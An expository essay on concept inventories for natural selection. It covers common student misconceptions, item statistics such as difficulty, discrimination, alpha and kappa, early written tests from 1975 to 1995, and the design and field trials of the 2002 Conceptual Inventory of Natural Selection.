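# Concept inventories of natural selection, and what a test about AI training would need

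## Natural selection, common misconceptions and how a concept inventory works

A concept inventory is a short test, usually multiple-choice, of a few central ideas in a subject. The wrong options come from mistakes that students make, so a wrong answer shows which mistake a person holds. The format began in physics in the early 1990s and spread to biology, where researchers had been setting written questions on natural selection since the 1970s. Natural selection suits the format because many people misunderstand it in the same few ways. Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, reviewed three decades of studies on groups from school pupils to trainee teachers and found that commonly fewer than one person in ten had a working grasp of the process.

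A concept inventory needs an answer key, so experts must agree on which answers are correct. They do agree on the core of natural selection. Gregory set out the definitions in eight leading textbooks, and although the wording differs, they share the idea that some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and not by luck. It is a separate question whether specialists agree as much about how training shapes AI models, which a comparable test on that subject would require.

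### How natural selection works

*Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education* (Kampourakis, 2020) uses the example of a population of green and brown beetles living on brown ground, where birds hunt them. With some invented numbers, the example shows every step of natural selection.

The beetles vary. New variants come from mutations, which are errors in the copying of DNA, and sexual reproduction reshuffles existing variants. Need does not affect which mutations arise, so a mutation for brown is no more likely on brown ground than on green. Most mutations don't affect survival, and most of those that do are harmful.

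Offspring inherit some of this variation. Brown beetles have mostly brown young.

More beetles hatch than can live to breed, and every species likewise produces more offspring than can survive. Gregory gives the extreme example of oysters, which may release 114 million eggs in one spawning, of which an average of two grow up to reproduce. Survival depends largely on luck, but not entirely. Suppose the birds see green beetles more easily, so that only 30% of green beetles live long enough to breed, compared with 60% of brown ones.

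The proportions then change. Suppose 1,000 beetles hatch in each generation, the adults die after breeding, and every survivor leaves the same number of young, all of its own colour.

| Generation | Green hatched | Brown hatched | Green that breed | Brown that breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 270 | 60 |
| 2 | 818 | 182 | 245 | 109 |
| 3 | 692 | 308 | 208 | 185 |
| 4 | 529 | 471 | 159 | 283 |
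| 5 | 360 | 640 | 108 | 384 |

Each row is calculated from the one above it. If p is the brown share at hatching, the brown share in the next generation is 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.3(1 − p)). For the first row, that gives 0.06 / 0.33, or about 18%. The brown share rises from 10% to 64% in four rounds, although no beetle changes colour.

Natural selection can work with far less than a twofold difference in survival. Gregory notes that a 1% difference in reproductive success is enough, given time. With a 1% advantage, the same arithmetic gives about 440 generations for the brown share to rise from 10% to 90%.

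The change stops if any one condition is missing. If all the beetles were green, the birds could not catch one colour more often than another. If the brown ones were only green beetles with mud on their backs, they would still survive more often, but their young would hatch green. If the birds hunted by smell, colour would not affect which beetles bred.

### Four ways to get the beetles wrong

Students with the most common misconceptions also predict that the population will end up brown, but they are wrong about how it happens. Because their prediction is correct, they can still hold these misconceptions after a biology course.

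Many people mistakenly believe that traits appear because organisms need them. They would say that brown colouring arose because the beetles had to hide from the birds. But the 100 brown beetles in the first generation were brown for reasons unrelated to birds, and 630 of the 900 green beetles died without breeding even though they needed to hide. Trusted sources make the same mistake. Gregory found a US National Institutes of Health web page that described microbes as resisting drugs "by changing their genetic structure", as though the drug prompted the useful mutation. In fact, the drug kills the susceptible microbes and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

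Another misconception is that use and disuse alter what offspring inherit, so that organs grow stronger over the generations if they are used and wither if they are not. Even Darwin attributed the loss of eyes in cave animals entirely to disuse. Someone with this misconception would think the beetles' green pigment faded because it was useless on brown ground. In fact, green beetles became rarer, but those in generation 5 are exactly as green as those in generation 1.

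The belief that parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives is even older. Gregory traces it through more than 2,000 years of scholarship. Someone who holds it might expect a green beetle darkened by its food to have dark young. The darker color might save that beetle from a bird, but its young would still inherit the green color, because a change in the body's cells does not reach the separate line of cells that makes eggs and sperm.

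Finally, people often think that every individual changes gradually, and the whole species with it. Under natural selection, generation 4 in the table has 529 green beetles and 471 brown ones. If every beetle changed gradually, all 1,000 would instead be some shade in between, which anyone could check by looking. Gregory argues that this misconception comes from a habit of thinking of a species as a single type and treating the differences between its members as unimportant.

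These ideas overlap, and people combine them. For instance, use and disuse makes sense only if offspring can inherit acquired traits. Gregory cites a study by Shtulman in which people who pictured the whole population transforming appealed to need three times as often as people who thought in terms of changing proportions. Training in biology doesn't reliably remove these ideas. Gregory also describes a test of 167 trainee teachers in New York, in which about a quarter explained change by need and about a fifth by use and disuse. The biology teachers among them held much the same misconceptions as the others.

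An appeal to need is one kind of teleological answer, which explains a trait by its purpose or the need it meets ("the beetles are brown in order to hide"). Kampourakis distinguishes two ideas that such an answer can express. Design teleology is the idea that the trait arose because someone intended it or the organism needed it, which is false of beetles. Selection teleology is the idea that the trait exists because it helped its past bearers leave more offspring, which is true of them. A teacher cannot tell from the words "in order to hide" alone which idea the student has in mind, and researchers disagree about how to score such answers.

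### What a concept inventory does that an exam does not

When asked what will happen to green beetles on brown ground once the birds arrive, a student with any of the four misconceptions can write "they will become brown" and get the mark. Ordinary exams contain many questions like this because they are designed to cover a syllabus and produce a grade, and they reward remembered facts and practised procedures. *Introduction to concept inventories for medical physics education* points out that students often score well on exams without completely understanding the core concepts.

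A concept inventory covers much less material but tests it in more depth. Most later inventories are modelled on the Force Concept Inventory, a set of 30 questions on Newtonian mechanics that make students choose between Newton's concepts and common sense. According to *How Well Do High-Achieving Undergraduate Students Understand School Algebra?*, Hestenes and colleagues, who developed the inventory, insisted that it probes belief systems and is not a test of intelligence. Teachers often give an inventory before and after a course to see which misconceptions the teaching has shifted.

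Most of the work in writing a concept inventory goes into the wrong options, called distractors. Each should match a known misconception. Authors usually begin by asking students open questions and turning the recurring mistakes into distractors. They then interview students to check whether each option is chosen for the reason its author intended. The Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection (CINS), published in 2002, has 20 multiple-choice questions with distractors of this kind.

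An invented question about the beetles shows how it works:

*Birds that hunt by sight moved into a valley with brown soil, where most of the beetles were green. Many generations later nearly all the beetles are brown. Which statement best explains the change?*

- A. The beetles needed to hide from the birds, so mutations for brown colouring appeared.
- B. Green pigment was no use on brown soil, so it grew weaker over the generations.
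- C. Beetles that darkened during their lives passed the darker colour on to their young.
- D. Every beetle hatched slightly browner than its parents, until all of them were brown.
- E. The few brown beetles already there survived to breed more often than the green ones.

Option E is correct because it includes variation that existed before the birds came, and unequal survival and breeding. Option A is meant for students who think that need produces traits. It deliberately includes the word "mutations", since a student can learn the vocabulary and keep the misconception. Option B matches use and disuse. Few students would probably choose it here, because colour is not something an animal exercises, and a question about the eyes of cave fish would identify more of the students who think this way. Option C matches the inheritance of acquired traits, and option D matches the gradual change of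 every individual.

If nobody in the class believed any of A to D, students would rule them out and choose E without understanding it. *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* treats this danger as the most critical point in the design of such tests. A physics experiment gives some support to the worry. In *ChatGPT's quality*, Küchemann, Rau and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date, write 100 mechanics questions without any student answers to draw on. They kept the best 15 and gave them to students together with the Force Concept Inventory. Experts had rated most of the 15 highly, but the students found them easier than the established questions. The researchers suggest that the distractors did not match real misconceptions. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the two sets of questions also differed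 in other ways.

Even a well-made question has limits. About one in five students who guess blindly will pick E. A student who believes both A and D can tick only one of them, so counting ticks understates how common each belief is. Researchers also disagree about what the answers reveal. The more widely accepted view is that misconceptions are stable beliefs that a person carries from one question to the next. Other researchers think that students make up an explanation on the spot from everyday intuitions. Gregory grants that they have some evidence, since naive explanations can be tentative and can differ from one kind of organism to another. If they are right, a student who picks A for beetles may be expressing only a passing thought, and may not pick A for cacti.

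### How researchers judge a test

The arguments over these tests depend on a few measures. Two of them apply to individual questions, which testing specialists call items.

Item difficulty is the share of people who answer an item correctly:

P = number correct / number of people

If 60 students out of 100 choose E, P is 0.60. A high value means an easy item, despite the name. Küchemann and colleagues use a recommended range of 0.3 to 0.9, while *The EvMed Assessment*, which describes a test of evolutionary medicine, cites 0.3 to 0.7 and says that no standard cut-off exists. In the ChatGPT experiment, the median P was 0.69 for the generated items and 0.57 for the Force Concept Inventory.

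Discrimination is how well an item separates people who do well on the whole test from people who do badly. One common version compares the top quarter of scorers with the bottom quarter:

D = (correct answers in the top quarter − correct answers in the bottom quarter) / size of a quarter

In a class of 100, if 20 of the top 25 and 5 of the bottom 25 choose E, then D is (20 − 5) / 25, or 0.60. A value near zero means the item does not separate strong students from weak ones. A negative value means the weak students did better, usually because an option is badly worded. The recommended minimum is 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the author. The ChatGPT items had a median of 0.45, compared with 0.62 for the Force Concept Inventory. Some researchers instead report the point-biserial correlation, which is the correlation between success on an item and the total score, and interpret it the same way.

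Reliability is the consistency of scores across questions, occasions or scorers. For consistency across questions the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and the variance of a right-or-wrong item is P(1 − P). If half the class gets each of 20 items right, each item has a variance of 0.25, and the variances add up to 5. If the total scores have a variance of 20, alpha is 20/19 × (1 − 5/20), or 0.79. When people who get one item right tend to get the others right too, the total scores vary more and alpha rises towards 1.

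Alpha also rises with the length of a test, so raw comparisons between tests of different lengths are unfair. Küchemann and colleagues found an alpha of 0.74 for their 15 generated items and 0.90 for the 30 items of the Force Concept Inventory, but they estimated that 30 generated items of the same kind would have reached 0.85. Alpha also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so twenty questions that all reward the same memorised phrase would have an excellent alpha.

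When people write explanations in place of ticking boxes, somebody has to score them, and consistency between scorers becomes the worry. Kappa measures agreement between two scorers after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two scorers read 100 answers, decide whether each mentions heritable variation, and agree on 90. If each scorer says "yes" to half the answers, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80. If each says "yes" to only 10 answers, they would agree on 82 by chance, because both say "no" so often, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. This matters for tests of natural selection because some of the ideas scorers look for appear in few answers.

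The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, places people and questions on one scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the distance between the person's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

chance of a right answer = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% for someone one unit above and 27% for someone one unit below. The advantage of b is that it should be the same whichever class takes the test, whereas P, the share of right answers, is higher in a strong class than in a weak one. This holds only if the answers fit the model, which requires all the questions to draw on a single ability and separate people equally sharply. The formula also makes no allowance for guessing, so the fit is slightly worse when a student who doesn't know the answer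 has a one-in-five chance of guessing it on a five-option question. Researchers therefore also use the model to find questions that fit badly, since these may be measuring something else.

These figures do not establish whether a score means what its users take it to mean. That is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a test's scores. *Application of validity theory and methodology to patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)* quotes this definition from the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The definition makes validity an argument about the scores rather than a property of the test.

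Suppose a class averages 9 out of 20 before a course and 14 after it, and the teacher concludes that the students now understand natural selection better. That conclusion holds only if the students chose the right options for the right reasons, the 20 questions cover the ideas that matter, and the gain did not come from having seen the questions before. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence. Mead, Kohn and colleagues (2019), in *Applying measurement standards to evolution education assessment instruments*, list the usual kinds: interviews in which students think aloud as they answer, surveys of experts on the content, statistical checks on whether the questions group together as intended, and comparisons with other measures and with other groups of people.

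The argument for a test's validity also has to be made again when the test is put to a new use. Mead and colleagues warn that evidence from trying a test on first-year students outside biology does not carry over to an advanced course in evolution. Calling a test "validated" is therefore incomplete without saying who took it and what conclusions the scores were meant to support.

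## The first written tests, 1975 to 1995

In 1975 the science educator Jungwirth gave students in Israel a test in which they read several descriptions of adaptation and chose the ones they accepted. Some descriptions were causal, some were teleological, and some were anthropomorphic, meaning that they credited animals and plants with human wishes. For the beetles on brown ground, an anthropomorphic option might be "the beetles tried to escape the birds and so turned brown", and a causal one "birds caught fewer of the brown beetles, which therefore left more young".

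Most students chose at least one anthropomorphic description rather than keeping to the causal ones. According to Gregory's tabulation of the results, only 9 to 12% of ninth-grade pupils avoided every anthropomorphic description, compared with 12 to 25% of eleventh-grade pupils and 33 to 49% of third-year university students of agricultural science. Students were usually drawn to the less obvious anthropomorphic options. Most students who chose an acceptable description also chose an anthropomorphic one, which Jungwirth could see only because the test allowed more than one choice. If it had allowed only one, some of these students would have chosen the acceptable description and passed.

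Students can accept a form of words on such a test without believing it. Jungwirth looked into this and found that most students took anthropomorphic descriptions literally. Tamir and Zohar's later interviews with 28 Israeli pupils, in 1991, gave less clear results. In the older group, 75% accepted teleological wording, but the interviewers classed only 16% of the reasoning as teleological and another 67% as partly teleological.

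Experts did not agree about the wording either. In 1977 Jungwirth asked about 220 people in Israel and Australia, including science education specialists, scientists, teachers and trainee teachers, to judge teleological and anthropomorphic descriptions meant for high-school teaching. The education specialists rejected the descriptions most often, and the trainee teachers hardly objected. The Australian scientists rejected them almost as often as the specialists did, while the Israeli scientists were fairly willing to approve them. A test that marked such wording wrong would therefore have failed some working scientists, regardless of how well they understood natural selection.

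### Brumby's medical students

In 1984 Brumby reported on a test of 150 first-year medical students in Australia, 32 of whom she also interviewed. The students had come straight from school, but one would expect them to do well because they had met demanding entry requirements in science. According to Gregory's summary, 10% had a sound understanding of natural selection, and 41% had at least a partial one. The students' main misconception was that individual organisms change to suit their surroundings.

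Five years earlier, Brumby had tested 65 first-year science students in Britain and found that 18% understood natural selection. Many of the rest had no idea of variation within a species, or thought that changes in the environment cause the mutations that organisms need. They also saw adaptation as a positive change in the survivors, when much of it consists of less suited individuals dying or failing to breed. The two groups differed in country, course and date, so the gap between 10% and 18% may not mean much. Both results show that students could get good marks in school science without understanding natural selection.

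### Bishop and Anderson's test of 1990

The most widely used of the early tests came from Michigan. In *Student conceptions of natural selection and its role in evolution*, Bishop and Anderson (1990) tested 110 students in a college biology course for non-majors. The students took the test before and after the course, anonymously and without a grade, so they had little reason to bluff. Mead and colleagues list the test as the "Evolution concept test" and count six items, some with written answers and others with rating scales.

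One written question was about cheetahs, which can run at more than 60 miles an hour. Students had to say how a biologist would explain the evolution of this speed from ancestors that could run at only 20. In another question, they had to do the same for blind cave salamanders, which evolved from sighted ancestors. Because students were asked for a biologist's explanation, those who rejected evolution could answer without endorsing it.

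The two animals invite different mistakes. Running fast is obviously useful to a cheetah, so a student can easily write that cheetahs needed speed to catch prey, or that they grew faster by running. Blindness has no obvious use, and the salamanders tempt students to write that the eyes withered because nobody used them. A good answer would say that in the dark, salamanders with defective eyes survived and bred as well as the others, or better if working eyes cost energy to build. (The wording of this question later became the subject of a quarrel.)

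A third item concerns ducks, whose ancestors were land birds without webbed feet. Students marked their views on five-point scales between two opposed statements. On one scale, the statements were that webbed feet appeared because the ancestral ducks lived in water and needed them, and that they appeared through a chance mutation. On another, students judged whether most ducks in each generation had slightly more webbing than their parents or about the same amount. "About the same" is the better answer, because the average rises when ducks with less webbing leave fewer young, even if most ducklings have no more webbing than their parents.

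A rating scale is quick to mark and shows how strongly a student favours one side. But it also gives students the idea of chance mutation, which they have to think of themselves when they answer the cheetah question. Bishop and Anderson used both kinds of question, so they could compare the ideas students recognised with the ideas they could produce.

They sorted the answers by three issues: the origin of variation (where a new trait comes from), the role of variation (whether differences between individuals matter to the outcome), and whether evolution changes the proportion of a population that has a trait or changes every member. The table gives the two sides of each issue and the share of students who gave the scientific answer before teaching. Its last column comes from Demastes and colleagues, who repeated the study in 1995 with 192 students, also from outside biology, at a university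 in Louisiana. Gregory reports both sets of figures.

| Issue | Scientific answer | Common misconception | Michigan, 1990 | Louisiana, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of variation | New traits arise by random mutation and sexual reproduction, and selection then acts on them | The environment or a need produces the trait | 0–5% | 4% |
| Role of variation | Individuals differ, and some leave more young | Differences within the species play no part | 16–31% | 11–17% |
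| Evolution as changing proportions | The share of individuals with the trait grows | The trait changes gradually in everyone | 0–17% | 6–7% |

The first row has the worst results in both places. A correct explanation separates the process that produces new traits from the process that determines which of them spread. Most students described a single process in which the environment altered the animals. A teacher who stresses only "adaptation to the environment" may not change this belief, because the phrase fits the students' explanation as well as the biologists'.

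The students did better after the course, but Bishop and Anderson judged the improvement only moderate, even with teaching materials designed for the purpose. The students had taken nearly two years of biology on average before the course, but neither the amount they had taken nor their belief in evolution was related to their scores before or after it. Bishop and Anderson concluded that most people on both sides of the argument over evolution and creation did not understand natural selection. A student's score on this test is therefore poor evidence of whether the student accepts evolution.

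High-school pupils did worse. Demastes and colleagues also tested 180 of them in Colorado, Tennessee and Wisconsin, and on each of the three issues rated none of the answers good and at most 9% fair. In *Conceptions of natural selection*, Settlage (1994) looked at whether pupils' mistakes changed in a regular way as they learned. He drew fifty pupils at random from about 200 who took a test before and after trying out new classroom activities on evolution. Before the activities, about one pupil in ten used the idea of variation and fewer mentioned mutation, while more than half appealed to need or to use and disuse.

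Asking the same questions in different places showed that the pattern was not peculiar to one college in Michigan. In *Development and Evaluation of the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection* (2002), Anderson, Fisher and Norman estimated that many hundreds of teachers and researchers had probably used the test by then. (Dianne Anderson is not the Anderson who worked with Bishop.) Nehm and Schonfeld (2008) later modified the test to make the Open Response Instrument (ORI).

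### Taking the wrong options from students

Written answers show what students think in their own words, but reading them takes time. A multiple-choice test is far more practical for a lecture course with several hundred students, provided students find its wrong options believable.

Tamir, who later carried out the interviews with Zohar, proposed a solution in 1971, before any of these tests existed. He suggested giving students an open question first and using their mistakes as the wrong options. Anderson and colleagues credit him with introducing this way to identify misconceptions and demonstrating its advantage in multiple-choice tests. A teacher who instead makes up the wrong options for the beetle question might offer "the green beetles moved to another valley" or "the birds stopped eating beetles", which probably few students believe.

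The mistakes that Tamir's method finds depend on the students and the question. Students at one college may not make the mistakes that are common at another, and an open question about cheetahs will bring out different mistakes from one about salamanders. Many students can also choose a mistake in print that few would write down themselves, as happened with Jungwirth's less obvious descriptions.

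Physics teachers made the best-known early use of the method. In 1985 Halloun and Hestenes published a test of what college students believe about motion before they start a physics course. Early versions required written answers, and the most common mistakes became the options in a multiple-choice version. Many students believe, for example, that a ball thrown upwards carries a force from the hand that gradually runs out. In Newton's account, the hand exerts no force on the ball after releasing it. A student can hold the mistaken belief and still calculate correctly how high the ball will go, so ordinary exams had not revealed it. Hestenes and other colleagues later built the Force Concept Inventory on this work.

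By 1990, biologists had their own list of common mistakes, much of it drawn from the written answers Bishop and Anderson collected from students. Turning the list into a multiple-choice test of natural selection was still difficult because several misconceptions lead to the same correct prediction.

### An answer and then a reason

Settlage and Odom tried to deal with this by asking for the prediction and the reasoning separately. In April 1995 they presented *Understanding Biological Change*, a two-tier test, at a conference in San Francisco. Treagust had set out the two-tier format for science teaching in 1988. Each question has one part for a fact and another for the reason.

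An invented version with the beetles would first ask whether most of the population will be green or brown many generations after the birds arrive. The second part would offer four reasons:

- The beetles needed to hide.
- The green pigment faded because it was useless.
- Beetles that darkened during life had dark young.
- The brown beetles survived to breed more often.

A student with any of the first three ideas will correctly answer "brown", but the second part will expose the mistake. Blind guessing is also less likely to succeed, because a student guessing from two answers and four reasons gets both parts right one time in eight, compared with one in five for a single question with five options.

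The invented question is flawed because all four reasons explain why the beetles became brown. A student who answered "green" will find no reason that fits, and can go back and change the first answer. To prevent this, the author needs reasons that are believable whichever answer the student gave.

Anderson and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to write two-tier questions on natural selection. Nearly every reason they could think of, especially the correct ones, pointed to only one answer, so they gave up the format. They thought it worked reasonably well for simpler subjects such as diffusion or Mendelian genetics, though other researchers had found problems even there. They suggested giving the test on a computer that shows a different list of reasons for each first answer, which was not possible on paper in a crowded lecture room. Their experience shows that the format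 is hard to write for, but it did not test Settlage and Odom's questions.

### Objections to the early tests

Anderson and colleagues had made good use of Bishop and Anderson's test, but they thought that it and the two-tier test were too simple and too abstract. They argued that earlier tests used hypothetical situations that often misled students. The duck item, for example, leaves out what the birds ate, what killed them and how much their feet varied, so students have to imagine these details, and a wrong answer may come from imagining them badly. Questions about populations that scientists had studied would supply this information.

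This argument is reasonable, but it rested mainly on their teaching experience, in which students who read a detailed account of real finches understood selection better than those who had only lectures and textbooks. That is evidence about learning, and a good way to teach an idea may not be the best way to test it. Details can also give away part of the answer. If a question mentions that finches' beaks vary, it can't show which students would have thought of variation unprompted, as the bare cheetah question can. Longer questions are also harder to read, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledged.

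They also objected that some of the older questions require students to predict evolution. On one of the duck scales, students predict what would happen to a population forced to live without water to swim in. They choose between many ducks dying because their feet do not suit the new conditions, and the ducks gradually developing feet without webs. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had insisted that even evolutionary biologists cannot make such forecasts. Nobody could say whether these ducks would die out, or whether enough of them would have less webbing for selection to favour it. But it can be fair to have students make a prediction if the question includes the information they need. For example, given the survival rates of green and brown beetles and the fact that colour is inherited, students should expect the brown share to rise.

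The remaining objection is that the tests covered natural selection directly but did not check whether students knew the ecology and genetics it depends on. This criticism applies more to ecology than to genetics, because the 1990 test did cover the origin and role of variation. One of the ecological ideas is biotic potential, the capacity of organisms to produce far more young than their surroundings can support. A student who thinks that nearly all young beetles live to breed has no reason to expect small differences in survival to matter. That student may say that cheetahs became fast because they needed to, and so may a student who knows how many animals die young but thinks that all cheetahs are alike. A teacher who reads the same wrong answer from both students cannot tell that one needs a lesson on population growth and the other a lesson on variation.

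## The Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection, 2002

Anderson and colleagues designed the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection (CINS) to show which ideas a student lacks. They divided the theory into ten concepts, wrote two multiple-choice questions on each, and based the wrong options on known misconceptions. They intended the test mainly for non-biology students, before and after a course. In 2008, Nehm and Schonfeld, who disputed what its scores mean, counted it as one of only two instruments for measuring knowledge of natural selection, along with Bishop and Anderson's written test.

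The team began by collecting written answers from students who weren't specialising in biology, using questions adapted from Bishop and Anderson, and added misconceptions from published research. They also interviewed seven advanced ecology students, looking for weaknesses in their reasoning, and found few. These students were least sure about where genetic variation comes from, but they still knew the right answers. Seven students who had chosen to specialise in ecology can't represent undergraduates in general, but they showed that a student can master the subject by the end of a degree.

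### Ten concepts with two questions each

Most of the inventory's plan comes from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who in 1982 presented natural selection as an argument from five facts to three inferences.

Three of the facts are about population growth and its limits: every population could grow exponentially, most populations reach a certain size and then stay fairly stable, and natural resources are limited. From these Mayr inferred that some offspring die before they can breed, partly because they compete for resources. The other two facts are that individuals vary in many characteristics and that they inherit many of these from their parents. Given the competition, Mayr inferred that individuals with an advantage in their particular environment are more likely to survive and breed. Finally, he inferred that populations change as helpful versions of genes become more common, and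 that enough change may produce a new species.

Anderson and colleagues turned each of these eight steps into a concept and added two more, the origin of variation and the origin of species. Mayr's steps do not explain how variation arises, a topic on which students had given some of their worst answers in Bishop and Anderson's test.

The table gives one misconception from the wrong options for each concept. The last column shows the share of the 206 students in the final trial who answered each of the concept's two questions correctly.

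| Concept | A misconception among the wrong options | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotic potential | Organisms only replace themselves | 1, 11 | 69.4%, 63.1% |
| Population stability | All populations grow over time | 3, 12 | 48.7%, 48.7% |
| Natural resources | Organisms can always get what they need | 2, 14 | 61.2%, 51.5% |
| Limited survival | Organisms cooperate and do not compete | 5, 15 | 67.2%, 42.3% |
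| Variation within a population | All members are nearly identical | 9, 16 | 52.0%, 80.6% |
| Inheritance of variation | Offspring inherit traits acquired during life | 7, 17 | 55.0%, 38.8% |
| Differential survival | The fittest are the strongest, fastest or cleverest | 10, 18 | 55.5%, 39.1% |
| Change in a population | Every member changes gradually | 4, 13 | 18.2%, 28.3% |
| Origin of variation | Mutations occur because an organism needs or wants them | 6, 19 | 14.5%, 33.7% |
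| Origin of species | Organisms become new species because they try or need to | 8, 20 | 41.4%, 22.3% |

(Anderson and colleagues swapped the labels of population stability and natural resources in the table where they report these shares. The pairing above follows their plan of the test, which lists the content of every option.)

The first four concepts cover the ecology that the earlier tests had left out. A student who thinks nearly all young animals survive should fail the questions on limited survival, and one who thinks all cheetahs are alike should fail those on variation. Asking two questions per concept also gives some protection against lucky guesses. Each question has four options, so a student who guesses blindly gets a given question right one time in four, but both questions on a concept only one time in sixteen.

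The two questions on a concept are not interchangeable. On variation within a population, 52.0% of students chose the right answer about guppies and 80.6% chose it about lizards. On limited survival, 67.2% were right about finches and 42.3% about lizards. The questions differ in wording and wrong options as well as in the animal, so we can't tell from these figures which difference mattered. But a teacher who used only one question from each pair would judge the class's understanding very differently depending on which one they used.

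### Real animals in place of invented ones

The 20 questions on the CINS cover three cases that biologists had studied, and a short passage introduces each case. The first eight questions are about finches of the Galápagos Islands, five are about guppies, and seven are about lizards from the Canary Islands.

The cases let students explain changes that researchers had measured. OpenStax's *Discovering How Populations Change* describes how Peter and Rosemary Grant and their colleagues have studied Galápagos finches every year since 1976. On one island, medium ground finches inherit differences in bill shape, and large-billed birds eat large, hard seeds more efficiently. The Grants found that bill shapes changed from one generation to the next.

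The biologist John Endler had run experiments on guppies. According to McGraw Hill's *Evolution in Action*, he added a predator, the pike cichlid, to some ponds of guppies. Fourteen months later, after about ten generations, the guppies in those ponds were drab, while those in the control ponds were still brightly coloured. He also moved drab guppies to a place without predators, and within two years the population had become more colourful.

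Real animals can be harder to describe briefly than invented ducks. The first version of the CINS included questions on blind cave salamanders, but interviews with students revealed serious problems with those questions. The salamanders are born with sight and later grow a membrane over their eyes, but they still respond to flashes of light. Anderson and colleagues could not explain this clearly in a short passage, so they replaced the salamanders with the guppies. They also dropped a set of questions on peppered moths before the final version. They had hoped to include a plant but found no suitable case, so the CINS covers only animals.

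They had also given up the two-tier format, because the reasons they could think of usually fitted only one of the facts. Instead, they combined fact and reason in each fairly long option, a style they took from Jungwirth's 1975 test. They wrote the options to separate students who make different basic assumptions about how the world works.

### From a concept to its wrong options

In the questions on change in a population, for example, the accepted idea is that unequal survival and breeding gradually change the proportions of individuals with different traits. Anderson and colleagues paired this with three misconceptions: that all members of the population change gradually, that offspring inherit learned behaviour, and that mutations occur to meet the population's needs. Question 4, on finches, and question 13, on guppies, each have one option for the accepted idea and one for each misconception.

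A later, abbreviated version of the test has a finch question on the same concept, which appears in *Appendix 1. Samples questions for the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection*. Students have to choose the best description of how a finch population evolves, answering as an evolutionary biologist would. The options are, in brief:

- A. The traits of each individual finch change.
- B. The proportions of finches with different traits change.
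- C. Mutations occur to meet the finches' changing needs.
- D. The environment causes specific mutations that help individual finches.

Option B is correct. Option A is tempting because the average beak in the population changes whether A or B is true. If deep-beaked finches increase from 20% of the population to 40%, the average beak gets deeper, and a student who hears only about the average can easily imagine every beak growing. Everyday English makes this mistake easier, since a phrase like "the finch" can mean one bird, a local population or a whole species. In options C and D, useful mutations arise because the finches need them (C) or because the environment directly produces them (D). This version has no option about learned behaviour.

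In the 2002 trial, 18.2% of students answered the finch question on this concept correctly, compared with about 25% expected from blind guessing. This suggests that the wrong options attracted students who had a definite idea in mind. Even fewer students, 14.5%, correctly answered question 6, on the origin of variation. All three of its wrong options describe mutation as a response to need, intention or the environment, so about 85% of the class chose an answer of this kind, minus any students who left the question blank.

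Battisti (2004), in *Prevalence of Teleological and Lamarckian Misconceptions of Natural Selection Among College Students*, analysed the answers of 1,192 students in an introductory course for non-majors. The four most difficult topics were change in a population, the origin of variation, the inheritance of variation and the origin of species, the same four that have the lowest average scores in the table above. Students with an average grasp of natural selection favoured options in which organisms change because they need or want to, or pass on acquired traits.

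In an interview during the first trial, a student whom Anderson and colleagues call Kim read a finch question aloud and explained why she chose one of these options. It mentioned "the need to be able to eat different foods", and she reasoned that finches that could not eat those foods would die. "So it was a need, it was essential," she said, and she called "need" the key word. Kim understood that the birds' lives depended on food, but she wrongly concluded that this need made their beaks change. The distractor was written to attract students who reason this way.

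On another finch question, she rejected an option that began by describing the finches as quite variable, although natural selection needs variation. She mistakenly thought evolution starts from one thing and produces the variety, so the birds could not have varied at the start. If they already had suitable beaks, she said, there was no reason to change.

### The three field trials

Anderson and colleagues tried out the questions at community colleges in southern California. The first trial, in the summer of 1999, involved about 100 students in biology courses for non-majors. The test had 20 questions, five for each of four animals. Each student answered half of them before being taught natural selection and the other half about ten days later, so nobody saw the same question twice. Five biology professors also took the test, and all chose the intended answers. This is good evidence that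 experts agreed on the answer key, though the team later replaced or revised many of the questions.

The students' scores barely rose after the teaching. Anderson and colleagues thought this unsurprising because the instruction was so short. The interviewed class had five hours of lectures and three of laboratory work. They may be right, but a test that failed to detect real learning would have given the same result. The students averaged a little under half marks on the questions about finches, moths and lizards, and the share of correct answers on individual questions ranged from 13% to 77%.

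The second trial, in the autumn of 1999, involved 53 non-majors and 43 biology majors, who answered the finch questions, the moth questions or both. Some classes answered them before studying natural selection and others afterwards. The team used the results to choose 12 questions on six concepts. They did not report how the majors compared with the non-majors, although clearly higher scores among the majors would have been useful evidence that the test measures knowledge of biology.

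Anderson and colleagues also checked how easily students could read the introductory passages. They deleted roughly every seventh word and had 15 to 23 students fill in the gaps in each passage. A score of about 60% indicates an easy text, and 40 to 60% indicates one that students can manage with some support. Students averaged 56% on the lizard passage, 53% on the moth passage and 43% on the finch passage. The team judged this the right level, but students get no support during a test, and the finch passage, which was the hardest, introduces eight of the final test's 20 questions. The check did not cover the answer options, which were also long.

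The team added questions on the remaining concepts, simplified some of the wording, and gave the full test to 206 non-majors in spring 2002. The students were in two sections of one course and had not yet studied natural selection. They had 30 minutes and earned extra credit for correct answers.

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 110 | 96 |
| Average score out of 20 | 8.21 | 10.42 |
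| Standard deviation | 3.07 | 3.31 |
| Range of scores | 1–16 | 3–20 |
| Reliability (KR-20) | 0.58 | 0.64 |

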